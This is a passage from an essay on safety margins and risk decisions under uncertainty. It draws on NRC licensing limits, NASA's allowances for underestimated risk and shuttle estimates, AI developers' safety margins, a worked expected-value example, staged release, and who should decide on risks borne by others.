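If the operator can't screen floods out and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling them, the operator must build the model or redesign the change so that it doesn't affect flood risk. If no standard exists, the operator can submit its bounding result. The closer the plant is to the risk limit, the more convincing an argument the NRC's reviewers want. The bounding result is a poor basis for deciding where to spend money, because it exaggerates one hazard and can hide the importance of others.

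### Risk limits and layers of defence

The limits themselves are in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. They apply to changes that an operator proposes to its licence, and they depend on how much the change adds to the frequency of core damage:

| Increase per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
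|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it, normally without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC treats these boundaries as approximate. Suppose a plant has a calculated frequency of 30 per million reactor-years, and a change that has no effect on flood risk would add 2. If a bounding analysis shows that the omitted floods contribute at most 50, the total is at most 82 and the request can go ahead. If the bound is 80, the total could be 112, and the operator needs a better flood analysis or a smaller change.

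A bound does not help against causes of failure that nobody has thought of. For these, the NRC relies on safety margins and on defence in depth, which means successive layers of protection, so that no single failure releases radiation. A plant operator may use its risk calculation as evidence that the layers remain balanced, but not as the only evidence. It must also preserve protection against common causes of failure, such as the flood at Fukushima. It should not rely too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment, as Uber did with the operators in its cars.

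Defence in depth has no natural stopping point, because another layer always adds some protection. In a voting record, the NRC (1999) named caution ("what if we are wrong") as a principal strength of traditional regulation, and the inability to measure how much each system affects risk as the principal weakness. The 2018 guide combines the two approaches. The NRC says it could have adopted a more lenient policy but chose a stricter one because new safety problems keep emerging.

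The guide puts the burden of proof on the operator that asks for a change. It is less useful for TEPCO's problem in 2008, when nobody was asking for a change and the question was whether existing reactors could keep running. Under these rules, an operator with an incomplete analysis can have its request denied, but it may keep running a plant whose analysis has the same gap.

### NASA's allowance for underestimated risks

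NASA has tried to work out how large a margin should be. In 2014 its safety advisory panel warned that the actual risk of flying Orion and its rocket could be much higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collect evidence on how wrong such calculations have been. Their best example is the Space Shuttle:

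| Date of estimate | Estimated chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

The 1982 figure came from engineering judgement, and the 1983 figure drew more on data. The 1995 assessment was more detailed but covered only some of the shuttle's systems. By the time Columbia was lost, NASA had lost two crews in 113 flights, or about one in 56, so the extra detail had not made the 1990s estimates more accurate.

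After the Columbia accident, NASA analysts applied their latest risk model to the shuttle as it had been at each earlier launch, and put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to estimate the risk that a good assessment would have found at the time. The actual risk was about five times that estimate just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times the estimate before the 87th flight.

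These ratios are rough. The shuttle completed its first 24 flights safely, which would have had only a 12 percent chance of happening if the risk had stayed at 1 in 12. The model may therefore give too much weight to causes that analysts knew had led to accidents. But other records support the same conclusion. Among rockets introduced between 1957 and 1999, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. Three nuclear accidents involved core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the rate predicted in a 1975 study, although three accidents are too few to measure a rate well.

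From this evidence, Benjamin and colleagues suggest an allowance for unknown and underestimated risks, expressed as a multiple of the calculated risk. It is zero for a system that has completed at least 125 flights and whose risk has levelled off. It is about one for a new system built from familiar technology under little time pressure, and about four for one with new technology, a tight schedule and managers who give cost or schedule at least as much priority as safety. Under extreme pressure it can reach nine. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100 and the allowance is four times the calculated risk, the calculated risk must be no more than

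1/100 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1 in 500

To choose the multiple, managers have to judge their own priorities, and few will admit that they put the schedule before safety. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) describes a related problem in which analysts who need to show that a system meets a target tend to put less effort into the model once the answer looks good enough. An outside reviewer should therefore choose the multiple, or at least check it.

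The allowance also doesn't apply when analysts have knowingly left out an important source of risk. In the aircraft example at the start, the true risk was eleven times the modelled figure. Even adding an allowance of four times the modelled figure would bring the estimate to only five times that figure. An engineer has to estimate or bound the known omission first, and then add the allowance for whatever else is missing.

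### Special conditions and margins for AI

When an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA issues special conditions intended to provide the same level of safety as those rules. This works well for a new kind of wing or control system, but less well for an ordinary aircraft flying in weather that the standards omit, because nothing about the design prompts anyone to ask for new requirements. The ATR, for example, had familiar de-icing boots and unpowered ailerons.

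AI developers have begun to use margins too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Each developer chooses the size of its margin, which must allow for limits in the risk assessment, such as tests that don't reveal everything a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, treats the result of any one test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do. Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds that a model is expected to reach before it becomes dangerous.

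A developer could set its margin using its own past forecasting errors. The actual rate of emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 was three times OpenAI's forecast. If the company would accept 10 cases per 100,000 replies, it would need a forecast of no more than 3.3 to allow for another error of that size. One release is thin evidence, so a developer would want forecasting errors from many. For tasks that last a day, the developer has no past forecasts to base a factor on, so an operating limit is safer than guessing one.

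### A worked choice

The available options can be compared even when nobody knows how dangerous the omitted condition is. Suppose a mission is worth 0.5 units and losing it costs 1,000. It meets the omitted condition once in 1,000 missions, and the chance of failure in that condition is q. The average yield of going ahead is

0.5 − (1/1,000 × q × 1,000) = 0.5 − q

An operating limit costs 0.1 per mission and cuts encounters tenfold. It yields 0.4 − 0.1q. Cancelling yields nothing.

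| Chance of failure, q | Go ahead | Operating limit | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.395 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

The limit gives a positive yield whatever the value of q, and it beats going ahead unless q is below 1/9. The operator therefore only needs to know whether q is above or below 1/9. Using the limit when going ahead would have been better reduces the yield by at most 0.1 per mission, while the opposite mistake can reduce it by 0.8.

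The result depends on the limit working. If crews often fail to recognise the condition, as pilots did with freezing drizzle, the limit might only halve the encounters. The limit would then yield 0.4 − 0.5q, which is negative when q is above 0.8.

### When a test is worth paying for

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If everyone agrees that q is above 1/9, the operator should use the limit, and finding out whether q is 0.3 or 0.6 would not change that choice.

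Suppose instead that engineers see an 80 percent chance that q is 0.01 and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.8. The average is 0.168, so the limit is the better choice and yields 0.383. A perfect test would let the operator go ahead in the safe case and keep the limit in the dangerous one. The average yield would then be

(0.8 × 0.49) + (0.2 × 0.32) = 0.456

The test is therefore worth about 0.073 units per mission. That would hardly cover the administrative costs for a single mission, but over a programme of 1,000 missions the test is worth up to 73 units. This is one reason for regulators or a whole industry to fund tests that no single operator would, such as the ash research that nobody funded before 2010.

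Real tests are imperfect, and the number of trials needed depends on how much confidence the operator wants. If engineers can create the condition on purpose, 26 trials in a row without a failure would bring the 95 percent upper limit on q below 1/9. An operator who starts by treating every value of q as equally likely would need only eight to bring the average estimate of q below 1/9, because that estimate is 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a failure, or 1/10 after eight. If the operator instead waited for the condition to occur naturally, eight encounters would take about 8,000 missions, and each encounter would put a real mission at risk.

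### Unknown encounter rates and permanent losses

Operators often don't know how often they will meet the condition either. Let r be the number of encounters per 1,000 missions. Going ahead then yields 0.5 − rq, and the limit yields 0.4 − 0.1rq. The limit is better when rq is above 1/9, but its yield is no longer positive in every case. If the condition occurs ten times in 1,000 missions and is always fatal, the limit yields −0.6, and the operator should cancel or find a stricter limit.

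Multiplying the average of r by the average of q can also understate the danger. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, r is 1 and q is 0.1, and in the other, r is 5 and q is 0.9. The averages are 3 and 0.5, which multiply to 1.5, but the average of rq is (0.1 + 4.5)/2, or 2.3. If the same gap in knowledge could make a condition both more common and more deadly than expected, the operator has to consider r and q together.

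If losing a mission also ends the whole programme and destroys 4,000 units of future benefits, the total loss is 5,000 units. Going ahead then yields 0.5 − 5q, and applying the limit yields 0.4 − 0.5q. The limit is now better than going ahead when q is above 1/45 instead of 1/9, and cancelling is best when q is above 0.8.

When missions are repeated, the choice also depends on how many losses the operator can survive. At q = 1/9 in the original example, going ahead and using the limit have the same average yield. But over 10,000 missions, the chance of at least one loss is 67 percent when going ahead and about 11 percent with the limit. An operator that can absorb several losses might be indifferent between the two, but one that could not survive a single loss should choose the limit. The same applies if the loss is a human life, which no later gain can restore.

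### Expected value, worst case and precaution

The rule used so far is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probability. The best objection to this rule is that the decision may depend on a probability that nobody knows, and an operator with money at stake can pick a convenient one. TEPCO's managers could always find a reason to regard a 15.7 m tsunami as unlikely. But any decision to proceed implies some view of the probability, and it is better to state that view so that others can challenge it. The operator can also publish the probability at which its choice would change, here q = 1/9, and let critics argue about whether the evidence supports a higher or lower value.

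A worst-case rule chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. With q at its highest value of 1, going ahead yields −0.5, cancelling yields 0 and the limit yields 0.3, so the rule favours the limit. But the answer depends on what counts as the worst case. If it means meeting the condition and losing the mission, both ways of flying can lose about 1,000, and the rule favours cancelling. The same reasoning would keep every aircraft on the ground. In April 2010, it would have kept flights grounded for as long as any ash remained, regardless of the losses from grounding them.

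It makes more sense to assume the worst case only for what is unknown and use ordinary probabilities for everything else, which is roughly what a bounding analysis does. This can still be too cautious, especially if an analyst combines the worst values of several unknowns when those values are unlikely to occur together. But if the decision would be the same even with those worst values, there is no need to argue further about the unknowns.

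Under a weak precautionary rule, scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Under a strong one, nobody may proceed with an activity until they have shown that it is safe. The best objection to such rules is that precautions have dangers of their own. Benjamin and colleagues report that NASA followed a directive from the US workplace safety agency and stopped using Freon to apply the shuttle's foam. The change unexpectedly increased the number of debris strikes and raised the estimated risk of losing the crew by about 80 percent.

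That objection defeats a rule that examines the proposed activity but not the alternative. It barely weakens the weak form, which still lets people compare the risks of taking a precaution with the risks of going without it. Watertight doors at Fukushima, for example, would have added little danger.

In the worked example, all three rules can lead to the operating limit, but the choice of rule matters much more if no limit is available. Without a limit, expected value favours going ahead, which yields 0.332 at the average q of 0.168, while cancelling yields nothing. The worst-case rule favours cancelling because q might be 0.8. Before arguing about which rule is right, people should look for a restriction with few drawbacks that makes the argument unnecessary.

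### When staged release works

Staged release can help developers learn about q while limiting the damage. The NRC expects operators to introduce a change more slowly when they are less sure of its effects. They must monitor it with measures that reflect the actual risk, and detect any deterioration long before it endangers the public. OpenAI's April 2025 trial, which measured users' approval, failed the first of these requirements.

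The method works when failures appear early, do little harm and can be reversed. A fault that makes a chatbot give wrong opening hours meets all three conditions. The developer can release an update to 1 percent of users, count the complaints and restore the old version within hours.

A staged rollout works poorly when failures are slow to appear. If a harm takes six months to become visible and the developer doubles the number of users every month, the system will have 64 times as many users when the first cases appear. Each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, which might be many months for emotional dependence on a chatbot.

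Rare and severe failures are even harder to learn about through staged deployment. In the worked example, a first stage of 20 missions has at most a 2 percent chance of a loss, even if q is 1. But it also has a 98 percent chance of never meeting the omitted condition, in which case the operator would learn nothing about q. A stage of 1,000 missions would still have a 37 percent chance of missing the condition, and if q is 1 it would probably end in a loss. When one failure is unacceptable, a stage small enough to be safe is usually too small to be informative, so the evidence has to come from tests that create the condition deliberately.

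Minor faults are sometimes early signs of severe ones. Youngblood and Dezfuli argue that many causes of failure first appear as anomalies too mild, or too luckily timed, to do harm, and that engineers should investigate all of these, not only the obvious near misses. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights as engineers removed faults, based on four vehicles including the shuttle. But engineers found many of those faults only after a rocket failed, and people can get used to mild warnings, as NASA did with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. A developer should therefore decide before release which results will stop the next stage, and give someone outside the release team the power to stop it.

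A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall every copy of a model whose files it has published. It therefore has to finish any staged testing before it publishes the files.

### Who should decide

The worked example counts every gain and loss equally, whoever receives them, but an operator may not. Suppose it keeps the whole benefit of each mission but bears only 100 of the 1,000 units lost when one fails, while people nearby bear the rest. For the operator, going ahead then yields 0.5 − 0.1q and the limit yields 0.4 − 0.01q. Going ahead is better for it at every value of q, even when failure in the omitted condition is certain, so an honest calculation can lead it to choose the wrong option for everyone else.

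Making the operator pay for all the harm would correct this in theory, but a company can go bankrupt, and its managers may have retired before the accident happens. TEPCO was liable regardless of fault and still did not buy watertight doors. Youngblood and Dezfuli say that someone deciding on behalf of others has to establish a claim of high reliability more carefully than someone who risks only their own interests. That is a good reason for requiring the operator to produce the evidence and having someone else judge it.

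An independent regulator is usually the best choice to make the decision, because it can count losses that the operator would ignore. But it may be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an accident and may never notice the benefits lost when it refuses permission. It may also depend on the operator for information, as Japan's regulator did. Publishing the estimates, the value at which the decision would change and the reasons for rejecting each restriction would make mistakes from either cause easier to spot.

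The people at risk should also have a say, and how much should depend on whether they can refuse the risk. Unlike the Artemis II astronauts, who chose to fly, children in Austin could not choose which cars passed their school bus. A fair rule would let an affected group ask the regulator for an operating limit, and require the operator to adopt the limit unless the operator can show that its drawbacks would outweigh the harm it prevents. This would be fairer than giving every affected group a veto, which would block many useful projects, including some that would make those groups safer.
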